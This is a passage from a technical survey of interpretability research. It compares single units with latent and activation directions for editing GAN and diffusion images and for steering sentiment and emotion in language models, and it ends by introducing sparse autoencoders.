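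The edits also have a limited range. For random latent vectors, the component along *n* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so fewer than one in a million lie more than 5 standard deviations from the boundary. When Shen and colleagues moved a face's latent vector beyond that distance, the face stopped looking like the same person.

### Projecting out a second attribute

Making a face older often also made it more masculine. The directions for age and gender had a cosine similarity of 0.49, and those for gender and eyeglasses had one of 0.52. These values were close to the correlations between the attributes in the generated faces (0.42 and 0.47). The generator had apparently learned from its training photographs that older men wear glasses more often.

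Shen and colleagues separated two attributes by subtracting from the first direction its projection onto the second:

*n*₁′ = *n*₁ − (*n*₁ · *n*₂)*n*₂.

With a similarity of 0.49, a step of 2 along the age direction also moves the face 0.98 along the gender direction. Subtracting the gender component from the age direction keeps the gender reading the same, because *n*₁′ · *n*₂ = 0.49 − 0.49 = 0. The same step then raises the age reading by only 1 − 0.49² = 0.76 times as much, so the user has to take a larger step to change age by the same amount.

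This worked well in the Progressive GAN but failed in part of a newer generator, StyleGAN. StyleGAN first converts the random vector *z* into a second vector, *w*, which then controls every layer. In W, the space of these second vectors, moving along the age direction added glasses even though that direction was nearly perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so subtracting the projection changed almost nothing. Perpendicular directions inside a generator therefore don't guarantee independent changes in the picture.

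### Directions without labels

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found directions without deciding in advance what to look for. They sampled many *w* vectors from StyleGAN and computed the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. A person then used a slider to move along each component and named any useful effects.

The leading components controlled large changes. When Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight of the 512 components in a cat generator and randomised the rest, the pose and camera angle stayed roughly the same while the cat's appearance changed. Fixing eight random directions had no such effect. But the component that turned a head also changed the person's apparent gender. Applying it to only the first three layers turned the head with fewer other changes, so the choice of layers can matter as much as the direction.

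Some edits failed much as the attempts to add doors to the sky did. A "wrinkles" direction made adults look older but barely changed children. A direction that made cars look sportier also moved them onto an open road, probably because advertising photographs show sporty cars there.

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, searched for directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. They trained a set of directions together with a second network, which received the images from before and after a shift and predicted the shift's direction and size. Both were trained to make these predictions accurate, which discourages directions with overlapping effects. One direction they found turned the background white while leaving the main object unchanged, an edit few people would have thought to look for.

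Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision judged whether each direction had a consistent effect on a single, easily described property. The table gives the average share of directions that passed.

| Generator | Random directions | Single coordinates | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Anime faces | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Progressive GAN, celebrity faces | 29% | 22% | 30% |
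| BigGAN, ImageNet | 19% | 66% | 69% |

For digits and anime faces, learning the directions was essential, but in BigGAN single coordinates did nearly as well as learned directions. This is surprising because the latent vector *z* has the same distribution along every direction, and Härkönen and colleagues argue that its coordinates are therefore no better than random directions. The network that processes *z* can still treat directions differently, however. A likely explanation is that this BigGAN splits *z* into pieces and sends each piece to a different layer, so a single coordinate affects one stage of image generation while a random direction affects all of them.

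### A chosen place or the whole picture

Latent directions are better suited to changing the whole image, while units give better control over where a change appears. A latent vector has no spatial positions, so a direction in it can change age, lighting or viewpoint across the picture but can't add a door where the user points. The units that Bau and colleagues switched on have feature maps, so a user can choose where to change them. Changing the viewpoint this way would require coordinating units across the whole map.

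This difference comes from the layer as much as from the choice between units and directions. Researchers can add a direction to a convolutional layer's activations at a single position, or raise a single unit at every position. Raising a single unit everywhere proved very precise in StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN.

### StyleSpace

For each layer, StyleGAN2 converts *w* into a list of numbers called styles. Each style controls the strength of one unit's feature map across the whole picture. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) studied the space of all these styles, which they called StyleSpace. For a generator of 1,024 by 1,024 pixel faces, it has 9,088 dimensions, of which 6,048 control feature maps and the rest control the conversion to colour.

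Wu and colleagues compared StyleSpace with latent spaces from earlier research, including W+, which gives every layer its own copy of *w* to edit. They used classifiers to label 500,000 generated faces with attributes such as grey hair and lipstick, then trained models to predict these attributes from each space. They report three scores, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement measures how far each number in a space relates to only one attribute, completeness measures how far each attribute depends on only one number, and informativeness measures how accurately the numbers predict the attributes.

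| Space | Dimensions | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First set of pictures* | | | | |
| Random vectors *z* | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleSpace | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| *Second set of pictures* | | | | |
| W+ | 9,216 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| StyleSpace | 9,088 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

StyleSpace has far more dimensions than W, which may make it easier to find a separate one for each attribute. The comparison with W+ is fairer because the two spaces are about the same size. StyleSpace still did better than W+, but by a smaller margin.

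Wu and colleagues next looked for styles with a local effect. They calculated which parts of 1,000 pictures were most sensitive to each style and compared those parts with regions such as hair and mouth. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map styles (30.9%) consistently affected one region, compared with 15.3% for cars and 7.8% for bedrooms. For each region of the face, the researchers considered the effects of between four and ten of the ten most localised styles meaningful. Separate styles controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring.

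To find the style for a chosen attribute, they looked for styles whose values in pictures with that attribute differed most consistently from the average. They found at least one well-separated style for 16 of 26 attributes, including smiling, lipstick and grey hair. For 14 of the 16, the top-ranked style was a correct one. In a test on three attributes, 20 example pictures were usually enough if the search was restricted to styles active in the right region. InterFaceGAN had used about 10,000 examples of each kind.

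The search found no such style for the other ten attributes. "Young" is the clearest case, because Wu and colleagues found separate styles for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, all of which are associated with age. Making someone look younger therefore requires changing several styles together, which means moving along a direction. For two of the ten, arched and bushy eyebrows, the search missed styles that the method for finding local styles had already found.

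### How much better a single style was

Wu and colleagues also used each method to change an attribute by the same amount, according to a classifier, and measured the average change in the classifier scores for all other attributes. Single styles caused smaller side effects than the directions from GANSpace and InterFaceGAN for all three attributes they tested: gender, grey hair and lipstick.

Each of those attributes has its own style, so the test does not cover "young" or "chubby". The test also compared single styles with directions in a different space, W. It did not include a fitted combination of styles, which Wu and colleagues named as future work. The results show that single units in one space can beat directions in another, but not whether single units would beat the best directions in their own space.

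A little algebra helps explain the advantage over W. The styles of a layer are

*s* = *Aw* + *b*,

where *A* is a learned matrix and *b* is a list of constants. Each style is therefore a reading along one direction in W, given by a row of *A*. Changing that reading without changing others is harder. Suppose *s*₁ = 0.8*w*₁ + 0.6*w*₂ controls hair, *s*₂ = *w*₁ controls glasses and *s*₃ = *w*₂ controls a hat. No movement in W can change the hair alone, because keeping *s*₂ and *s*₃ fixed also fixes *w*₁ and *w*₂. An edit in StyleSpace can simply set *s*₁. StyleGAN2 computes 9,088 styles from 512 numbers, so nearly every movement in W changes thousands of styles.

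W+ largely removes this restriction, since each layer has its own 512 numbers and at most 512 feature maps to control. W+ and StyleSpace then differ mostly in their axes. Each coordinate of W+ feeds into all the styles of a layer, while each coordinate of StyleSpace is a single style that acts on one feature map. StyleSpace therefore has a privileged basis, and its advantage over W+ resembles the result of the rotation test in classifiers. A researcher looking for single-unit controls should start where the architecture handles units separately.

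The extra freedom of StyleSpace can be a drawback when editing real photographs. When Wu and colleagues searched for latent values that reproduced a photograph, StyleSpace gave the closest copy but the least natural edits, and W did the reverse. Because the StyleSpace search could set every style separately, it found combinations that the generator never produces on its own. Wu and colleagues got a reasonable compromise by training a network to estimate the styles and then refining its estimate for only 50 steps.

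### Editing the weights

Changing a generator's weights affects every picture it makes afterwards, while setting a unit or moving a latent vector affects only one. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, the source of the watermark comparison, Bau and colleagues treat a layer as a memory that links keys to values. A key *k* is the list of activations at one position, such as the top of a tower, and the value *v* = *Wk* determines what the next layers draw there.

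To make towers end in treetops, they assign a new value to the tower key while keeping the values of all other keys as close as possible to the old ones. For a linear layer, the best solution is the kind of single-direction change that removed the watermarks, with

*d* = *C*⁻¹*k*,

where *C* records how strongly the units are active, and active together, across ordinary pictures. Suppose a key is (1, 1), the first unit has a mean squared activation of 100 and the second of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then *d* is (0.01, 1). The edit relies almost entirely on the second unit, because a change tied to the busy first unit would affect many other pictures.

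Bau and colleagues tested the method by replacing domes with pointed spires in 10,000 pictures of churches. The table compares the method with two less restricted ways of changing the weights.

| Weights changed | Dome pixels correctly changed | Visible change elsewhere (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 41.2% | 0.36 |
| One layer, without restriction | 80.7% | 0.29 |
| One layer, along a chosen direction | 92.0% | 0.02 |

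Restricting the edit to one layer doubled its success, while limiting its direction protected the rest of the image. Replacing domes with trees was harder. Only 48.7% of dome pixels changed correctly, presumably because the generator's training images included no trees growing out of buildings.

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the same kind of edit to classifiers, for example to help one recognise vehicles with wooden wheels. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) builds on that work.

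### Directions in diffusion models

Most research on controlling generated images has since moved to diffusion models, which usually take a written prompt. *SCALEX* (2025) explains that the repeated denoising steps and multiple inputs make meaningful directions harder to find than in a GAN. Some methods have to recompute their edit at each step, so they don't produce a direction that users can reuse.

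Researchers have found directions in the prompt's representation, in the network's activations and in its weights. For example, *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) derives them from the weights alone, without generating any images. Researchers have also applied arithmetic with concepts to image generators of other designs, as in *Attribute Token Arithmetic* (2026).

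Users usually control a direction with a slider. Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *SliderEdit++*, tested sliders on 57 kinds of edit and found that many don't work smoothly. For example, hair might keep its colour for most of the slider's range and then change suddenly. Many sliders scale a small learned change to the model's weights. The effect of that change passes through many nonlinear layers, so equal steps of the slider need not produce equal steps in the picture. Sliders also interfered with one another.

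Zarei and colleagues trained their sliders so that the model's prediction at a midpoint stays close to the average of the predictions on either side. They also trained different sliders to shift the predictions in perpendicular directions, much as Shen and colleagues had separated age from gender. The sliders scored 18.5% higher overall than the best earlier method on their own benchmark.

### Features and neurons in diffusion models

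Sparse autoencoders provide a ready-made list of directions. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) used autoencoder features to predict an image's layout from the first diffusion step. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) steered image generation by amplifying features of the prompt.

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one such feature can change an image. If a user asks for a "red dress", for example, the method finds the feature whose most activating image patches best match those words, then adds that feature's direction to the activations only where the dress is. This combines a direction with control over location, which was the strength of GAN dissection.

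They compared the result with a new prompt and with a dense direction. They computed this direction from the difference between the original picture's activations and those of a picture made with the new prompt. The table shows the averages over 1,000 edits in one model, with both measures multiplied by 1,000. The feature comes from the best of 15 autoencoders.

| Edit | Gain in match with the request | Change outside the target |
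|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 37.9 | 393 |
| Dense direction | 38.8 | 147 |
| Single feature | 33.4 | 166 |

The single feature achieved 86% of the dense direction's gain without access to a finished example. The average across all 15 autoencoders was 79%. Both internal edits disturbed the rest of the picture much less than a new prompt did. The gains are somewhat inflated because Xu and colleagues chose the best strength for each picture after seeing the results. Autoencoders with more accurate reconstruction were not always more useful. One reproduced its layer almost perfectly but used only 1.5% of its features, which left few to choose from.

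There is less evidence about ordinary neurons in diffusion models. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) selects "concept neurons" when teaching a model new concepts. It found largely the same neurons for different prompts, so its method first discards neurons used for image generation in general. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) changed the weights through which the prompt influences the picture. Halving these weights hardly affected the model's images of cats, but rotating each neuron's weights independently made the images much worse. What a neuron responds to, and how that relates to what its neighbours respond to, seems to matter more than the size of its weights. Bau and colleagues added and removed concepts in GANs by setting the activations of groups of units, but neither experiment tests whether setting one neuron's activation can do this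 in a diffusion model.

Single units have nevertheless found a new use in diffusion models. These models have no ready-made set of separate controls, so Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) borrow controls from StyleSpace in *GeoNaviDiff*. They change one style in StyleGAN2, feed the pictures from before and after the change to a diffusion model, and record how the model's activations differ. Another network learns to predict this difference for any photograph, style and denoising step. They report that their method's edits are more faithful and more selective than those of the methods they compared it with.

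One number in the GAN becomes a direction across many units in the diffusion model, and that direction varies with the picture and the step. The method requires a StyleGAN2 generator with well-separated styles for the kind of picture being edited, but in Wu and colleagues' bedroom generator, fewer than one style in twelve had a consistently local effect.

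## How did sentiment become a direction in transformer language models?

Researchers have studied sentiment both as a single unit and as a direction, so it can be used to compare the two approaches outside images. In 2017, researchers found a single unit in OpenAI's LSTM that tracked the sentiment of a review. In 2023, researchers who studied sentiment in transformers, the design behind most current language models, looked for directions from the start.

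### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. The list has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL. Each layer adds to the stream first through an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then through an MLP step, which contains the neurons and processes each token separately. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron individually, but the model doesn't do this to the numbers in the residual stream, so little in the architecture favors representing a concept with a single one of them.

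### Five methods, similar directions

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, started from made-up film reviews that differ only in an adjective and a verb, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" or "horrible" and "hated". They recorded the stream at the adjective and looked for a sentiment direction with five methods:

- the difference between the average activations for positive and negative adjectives;
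- the line between the centres of two clusters, found without labels;
- the first principal component, also found without labels;
- the weights of a linear probe;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that changing the reading along it changes the model's answer.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between the five sentiment directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. None had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues concluded that all five were noisy versions of the same direction.

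The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all used the same adjectives, which differed mainly in sentiment. The directions' behavior on other text is more informative. For tokens from ordinary web text with extremely high or low readings, GPT-4's sentiment labels matched the directions 78% to 89% of the time. The readings also respond to context. In "You never fail", the reading for "fail" changes from negative to positive after a few layers. Across 27 such examples, the reading changed sign between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

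### Swapping and removing the sentiment reading

To test whether a model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and swapped only the reading along it. If *d* is the direction, with length 1, and *a* and *b* are the two texts' activations, the new activation is

*a*′ = *a* + ((*b* − *a*) · *d*) *d*.

If *a* has a reading of −2 and *b* a reading of 3, the swap adds 5*d* to *a* and leaves its readings in all perpendicular directions unchanged. The table shows how often the swap reversed the answer of Pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, at the best layer for each method.

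| Method | Made-up reviews | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Two clusters | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

All five directions had much more effect than a random one, but on real film reviews only DAS reversed more than a fifth of the answers. DAS has an advantage because it is trained to change the model's output. Using two or three dimensions instead of one lowered its success on the Treebank to 49.0% and 39.4%, so a larger subspace did not generalise better.

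The removal test used a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, and only Treebank reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the DAS direction from the activations at every token in every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

The model stored much of the sentiment at commas. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, while replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average lowered it by 19. So nearly everything the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along that one direction.

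The model seems to use punctuation to summarise the phrase before it. In short stories about people who love or hate parties, changing the activations at the commas weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 37%, about as much as changing them at the words before the commas (38%). When 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase, the full stop had 15% more effect than the phrase itself.

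### How this compares with fixing one LSTM unit

The LSTM had to carry sentiment forward in its memory cells as it processed a review. A transformer can store that information at a comma's position and retrieve it later through attention, so it doesn't need one cell that stays active throughout the review.

Both teams also changed the sentiment of generated text. Radford and colleagues fixed the LSTM unit's output at +1 or −1 at every step, which overwrote whatever the unit had computed. Tigges and colleagues added multiples of their direction to the residual stream, which shifts the sentiment value but keeps the information already there. As the multiples became more negative, GPT-2 small's continuations of a glowing review became more hostile. It is hard to judge from these demonstrations how reliable either method is, because the first consisted of ten printed samples and the second used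 a single prompt.

Removing the sentiment direction lowered the transformer's accuracy by 38 points, while deleting the LSTM's sentiment unit from a classifier's input lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. But Tigges and colleagues intervened throughout a running model, and Donnelly and Roegiest deleted only a final value that the classifier received, so the gap can't show that the transformer depends more on its direction than the LSTM did on its unit.

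Tigges and colleagues point out that the sentiment neuron also implies a linear representation, since a single unit is a direction too. The main change from 2017 to 2023 was therefore in how the sentiment direction lined up with the model's axes. In the LSTM it lay along one axis, which the gates may have favored, while in transformers it had weight on many of the residual stream's coordinates.

### Steering with a difference of means

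The simplest of the five methods is also a general way to steer a model. Take a set *P* of texts that show a property and a set *N* that don't, and subtract the average activations:

*d* = (1/|*P*|) Σ *a*(*p*) − (1/|*N*|) Σ *a*(*n*).

Here |*P*| is the number of texts in *P*. While the model runs, add a multiple of the result to its activations:

*a*′ = *a* + α*d*.

Suppose two units average (3, 2) for positive texts and (1, 3) for negative ones. Then *d* is the difference, (2, −1), and adding it to the negative average gives the positive one. The subtraction cancels anything the two sets share, such as a topic, but *d* also includes any differences unrelated to sentiment.

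*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that one pair of contrasting prompts can be enough to find a steering direction. Its method, activation addition, runs the model on both prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the residual stream at one layer. It then adds a multiple of the difference to the stream at the first few tokens of the user's prompt. With a "wedding" vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2 XL's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

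A later version of the paper tested whether the "Love" minus "Hate" vector could make models continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Disfluency in the table measures how unlikely the text is under another language model, so lower is better.

| Model and intended change | Success without steering | Success with steering | Disfluency without | Disfluency with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
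| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-3, positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| LLaMA-3, negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |

Turner and colleagues' steering raised success by 12 to 26 percentage points but made the text less fluent. Fixing the LSTM unit had raised the share of generated Amazon reviews with the intended sentiment by 7.5 points. Neither method comes close to complete control, and the tasks differed because fixing the unit reinforced the original review's sentiment, while steering worked against the original sentiment.

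The changes to the stream can also be large. An "Anger" minus "Calm" vector worked when scaled up ten times, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. Surprisingly, the model still wrote coherent sentences. It also did so with a random vector of that size, so coherence alone doesn't show that a vector matches something in the model.

Turner and colleagues also tried adding only the first part of the wedding vector, which has 1,600 numbers. The share of wedding words rose fairly smoothly as they included more of the vector. For one prompt, the first 1,120 numbers worked better than all 1,600, which they took as evidence that the wedding feature lines up with the axes. But the full vector may have been too strong for that prompt, and the smooth rise suggests that the feature doesn't line up with the axes. If a direction is spread evenly over the axes, the first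 half of its numbers still has a cosine similarity of √0.5, or 0.71, with the whole, so adding that half should have a partial effect.

### Representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extended this kind of work into a general approach to reading and controlling concepts. To read a concept, they prompt the model to consider how much of it a text contains and record the residual stream at the last token. They then compute the difference in activations between paired texts and use the first principal component of these differences as the "reading vector" *v*. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough.

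To control the concept, they add or subtract *v*, or remove the reading along it:

*R*′ = *R* − ((*R* · *v*) / |*v*|²) *v*,

where *R* is the activation. This is the operation that Tigges and colleagues used to remove sentiment. Zou and colleagues also use "contrast vectors", which they compute afresh for each input by running it with two opposing prompts. These worked better than a fixed vector but take more computation.

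"Representation Engineering" applied its method to emotions, using more than 1,200 short scenarios that never name the emotion they suggest. Across the layers of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, the activations gradually separated into six groups, one each for happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Some scenarios formed separate groups for mixed emotions, such as happiness with sadness.

A reading vector can pick up associations as well as the intended concept, as TCAV's "CEO" vector did with pinstripes. A vector for immorality also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues recommend testing whether removing a direction destroys a behaviour and whether restoring it brings the behaviour back. Most of their own experiments test correlation and the effect of adding a vector, so they provide more evidence that a direction influences a behaviour than that the behaviour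 requires it.

### Continuation or rediscovery?

The three 2023 papers repeat much of what vision researchers did between 2015 and 2020. A linear probe for sentiment resembles a TCAV concept vector, and adding a vector to the residual stream resembles shifting a GAN's latent vector to change a generated face.

Zou and colleagues clearly knew the earlier work, since they cite the sentiment neuron, network dissection, Net2Vec, TCAV, GAN dissection and the face-editing work of Shen and colleagues. Yet they write in their introduction that the view of cognition as patterns across populations of neurons "currently has no analogue in machine learning". That is hard to reconcile with their citations, which also include a 1984 work by Hinton on distributed representations.

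Turner and colleagues cite work on arithmetic with word vectors and two 2016 papers that used vectors to make generated faces smile. They don't cite the sentiment neuron, the dissection papers or TCAV. Tigges and colleagues cite the sentiment neuron, the multimodal neurons in CLIP and *Zoom In*, but not network dissection, Net2Vec or TCAV.

Both of these papers also cite *Toy Models of Superposition*, which was co-written by Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*. Through this line of work, some of the people who had developed the idea that concepts are directions in vision models brought it to language models. All three papers also cite work on editing facts in GPT co-written by David Bau, who had helped develop network dissection.

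The shift therefore mostly continued earlier ideas, with some rediscovery of methods. A missing citation doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of a paper, but the experiments also suggest rediscovery. Fong and Vedaldi had compared fitted directions with the best single unit. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as their control, and relied on the design of the residual stream to explain why sentiment was not on one coordinate axis. Language researchers largely skipped the comparison between units and directions that had persuaded many people in vision.

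### Sentiment that varies with tone and audience

Tigges and colleagues doubted that they had found a single, universal sentiment direction, and suspected that it might split into more specific features, as other directions do in sparse autoencoders. They also found a separate direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If *x* is that direction and *y* is sentiment, then *x* + *y* represents positive sentiment and *x* − *y* negative sentiment. Either pair describes the same plane, so there's no definite answer to whether the model has one sentiment direction with two ends or two separate directions.

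Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested how much information about sentiment a single direction leaves out. They had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation. Each event appeared in four tones, such as formal and casual, and for four audiences, such as specialists and children, giving 3,536 texts. They then subtracted the activations of each negative version from those of its positive counterpart.

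In versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference for new events had a cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with the direction from the training events. But removing that direction from individual differences left 83% to 91% of their length.

Averaging explains how both can be true. Suppose each difference has a length of about 1, with a component of 0.44 along the shared direction and 0.9 perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular components are unrelated from pair to pair, averaging 132 pairs (33 test events in four tones) shrinks them to about 0.9/√132, or 0.08, while the shared component stays at 0.44. The average then has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the shared direction, although that direction accounts for only about a fifth (0.44²) of each difference's squared length.

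A simple classifier could identify a pair's tone from the rest, with accuracy 11 to 36 percentage points above a strict baseline from shuffled labels. For audience, the margin was 5 to 33 points. When Du and colleagues steered Llama with the tone-related part, blind judges found that the steered text matched the intended tone better in 92.8% of comparisons. The text kept the requested sentiment in 98.7% of cases.

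Some of what remains must come from wording, because a formal complaint differs from formal praise in more than its sentiment. The result doesn't contradict the removal test of Tigges and colleagues, since a model could classify sentiment mainly from the shared direction and use the rest to choose its words. But it means that a single direction describes only a small part of how the model's activations differ between positive and negative texts.

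### Emotion directions and sentiment tasks

Emotion directions might also capture sentiment, since joy is usually positive and anger negative. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather et al., 2026) tested this in two small Qwen2.5 models. The researchers computed eight directions, each the average activation for one emotion minus the average for the other seven. A probe given only a tweet's readings along these eight directions classified its sentiment with 88.7% accuracy in one model and 90.7% in the other.

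Removing the emotion directions had much less effect. On tweets, it lowered the two models' accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than an equally large random change did. On film reviews from SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Treebank, the extra drops were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

These losses are much smaller than the 38 points in Tigges and colleagues' test, but the intervention was much weaker. Khan and colleagues changed one layer instead of all of them, and limited the size of the change to match the random removals. The smaller model's stream has 896 numbers, so removing seven random dimensions takes away an average of 7/896, or 0.8%, of an activation's squared length. Matching the size makes the comparison with random directions fair, but it can't show how much damage complete removal would do.

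The emotion readings did not clearly help correct the models' mistakes either. On 20,000 Amazon reviews, classifiers that combined these readings with the model's own preference for "positive" or "negative" beat the unaided model, but they did not consistently beat classifiers that used only that preference.

### From emotion directions back to neurons

Some of the sentiment direction in the stream comes from MLP neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the stream, multiplied by its activation. Tigges and colleagues found that a few neurons in GPT-2 small align with the sentiment direction far more closely than most. Several had recognisable roles. One responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another responds to "but" after "not bad".

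Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, did this systematically for six emotions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. If neuron *j* has activation *g*ⱼ and adds the list *w*ⱼ to the stream, its contribution to emotion direction *v* is

*c*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ (*w*ⱼ · *v*).

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and its list has a reading of 0.3 along "anger", it adds 0.6 to the anger reading. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by their average contribution, then set the top ones to zero while the model answered in a requested emotion. Zeroing two to four neurons per layer sharply reduced the emotion readings. Zeroing up to 128 per layer reduced them only a little further, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

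Removing the neurons that add most to a reading will normally lower it, so the drop is partly a product of the test's design. But the design didn't guarantee that the effect would be concentrated in so few neurons. This concentration suggests that an emotion can be spread across the residual stream even though a small number of neurons contribute much of it. The test measured readings inside the model, so it doesn't show how much less emotional the text would have been.

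To control which emotion the model expressed, Wang and colleagues selected neurons and attention heads (the separate parts of an attention step) across all layers and shifted their activations by the typical difference for that emotion. The model then expressed the intended emotion in 99.65% of test cases without being asked to, compared with 91.22% for adding emotion directions to the residual stream. The gap was largest for surprise, at 100% against 67.71%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding directions worked in over 92% of cases for happiness and surprise but in fewer than 5% for the four negative emotions.

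The neurons selected for different emotions overlapped by only about 6% on average, while the attention heads overlapped by 45%. The higher success rate doesn't establish that neurons are better controls than directions, because Wang and colleagues changed components throughout the network, chosen by their measured effects, but added the directions in only ten layers. Their shift to the components was also a direction, with weight only on the selected components, much like the sets of 20 units that Bau and colleagues used to draw doors.

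## Are neurons or learned features the better units for explaining language models?

By 2023, many researchers had stopped trying to explain language models through neurons, which seemed to respond to too many unrelated things. They instead trained separate networks to extract cleaner units, called learned features. Wang and colleagues later used neurons to control emotion in a language model, and recent studies have found that neurons can explain parts of a model's behaviour about as compactly as learned features do. Most of these successes involve small groups of neurons rather than single ones.

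### Neurons for tense, number and gender

An early attempt to control a network's language output through its neurons used translation LSTMs. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Anthony Bau (not David Bau, of network dissection), Belinkov and colleagues (2019) trained 18 networks on United Nations documents. They assumed that an important neuron would have counterparts in other networks, so they ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network.

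Setting the top 50 of 500 neurons to zero lowered one network's BLEU score by 15 to 20 points. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Zeroing the bottom 50 neurons lowered the score by only 2 or 3 points. But removing five directions, chosen by a related method, lowered it by about 15 points. Those directions mostly identified particular words.

Some neurons were easy to read. One was active inside parentheses, and another was positive for verbs in the present tense and negative for verbs in the past, including irregular ones such as "held". To change the tense of a translation, Bau and colleagues took the neurons that best predicted tense and set them, at the verb, to

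α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂).

Here μ₁ is a neuron's average for the desired tense, μ₂ is its average for the other tense, and β controls how far to overshoot μ₁. If a neuron averages 0.4 for the present and −0.2 for the past, and the desired tense is the present, β = 1 sets the neuron to 1.0.

This changed the past to the present in up to 67% of cases and lowered the BLEU score by 2 points. The best success rates for number and gender were 37% and 21%, each with five neurons. Bau and colleagues suspected that the network spreads these properties over more neurons, although changing more than five did not help. Gender may also be harder to change because a Spanish noun's gender is fixed, so the translation needs a synonym of a different gender.

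### GPT-4's descriptions of neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the labelling of neurons. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. A model then used only that explanation to guess the neuron's activations, and the explanation's score measured how well the guesses matched the real values. OpenAI's announcement included explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the version of GPT-2 used in the study.

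Most of the neuron explanations from OpenAI's tool scored poorly, as OpenAI's Jeff Wu acknowledged in a report reprinted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then tested whether each neuron fired on all the texts that fit its explanation and on no others, and whether it affected how the model used the concept described. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

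A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning or that the explanation is bad. GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, so the scores probably made the neurons look somewhat harder to explain than they were.

Sparse probing trains a linear probe restricted to a few neurons and measures how accurately it detects a concept, so it needs no written explanations. If one neuron does as well as 50, the information is concentrated. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, credit Gurnee et al. (2023) with showing that a few neurons are often enough. They add that this encouraged the view of a polysemantic neuron as a mixture of underlying features. That view gives researchers a reason to recover the features themselves.

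### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder does this without a list of concepts. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which has many more units than the activations it receives. For an activation *x*, it computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*) and *x*′ = *Df* + *b*,

where *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* are learned. The first step produces a long list *f*, most of whose entries are zero, and the second tries to rebuild *x* from it. In the original version, training minimises

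|*x* − *x*′|² + λ Σ |*f*ⱼ|.

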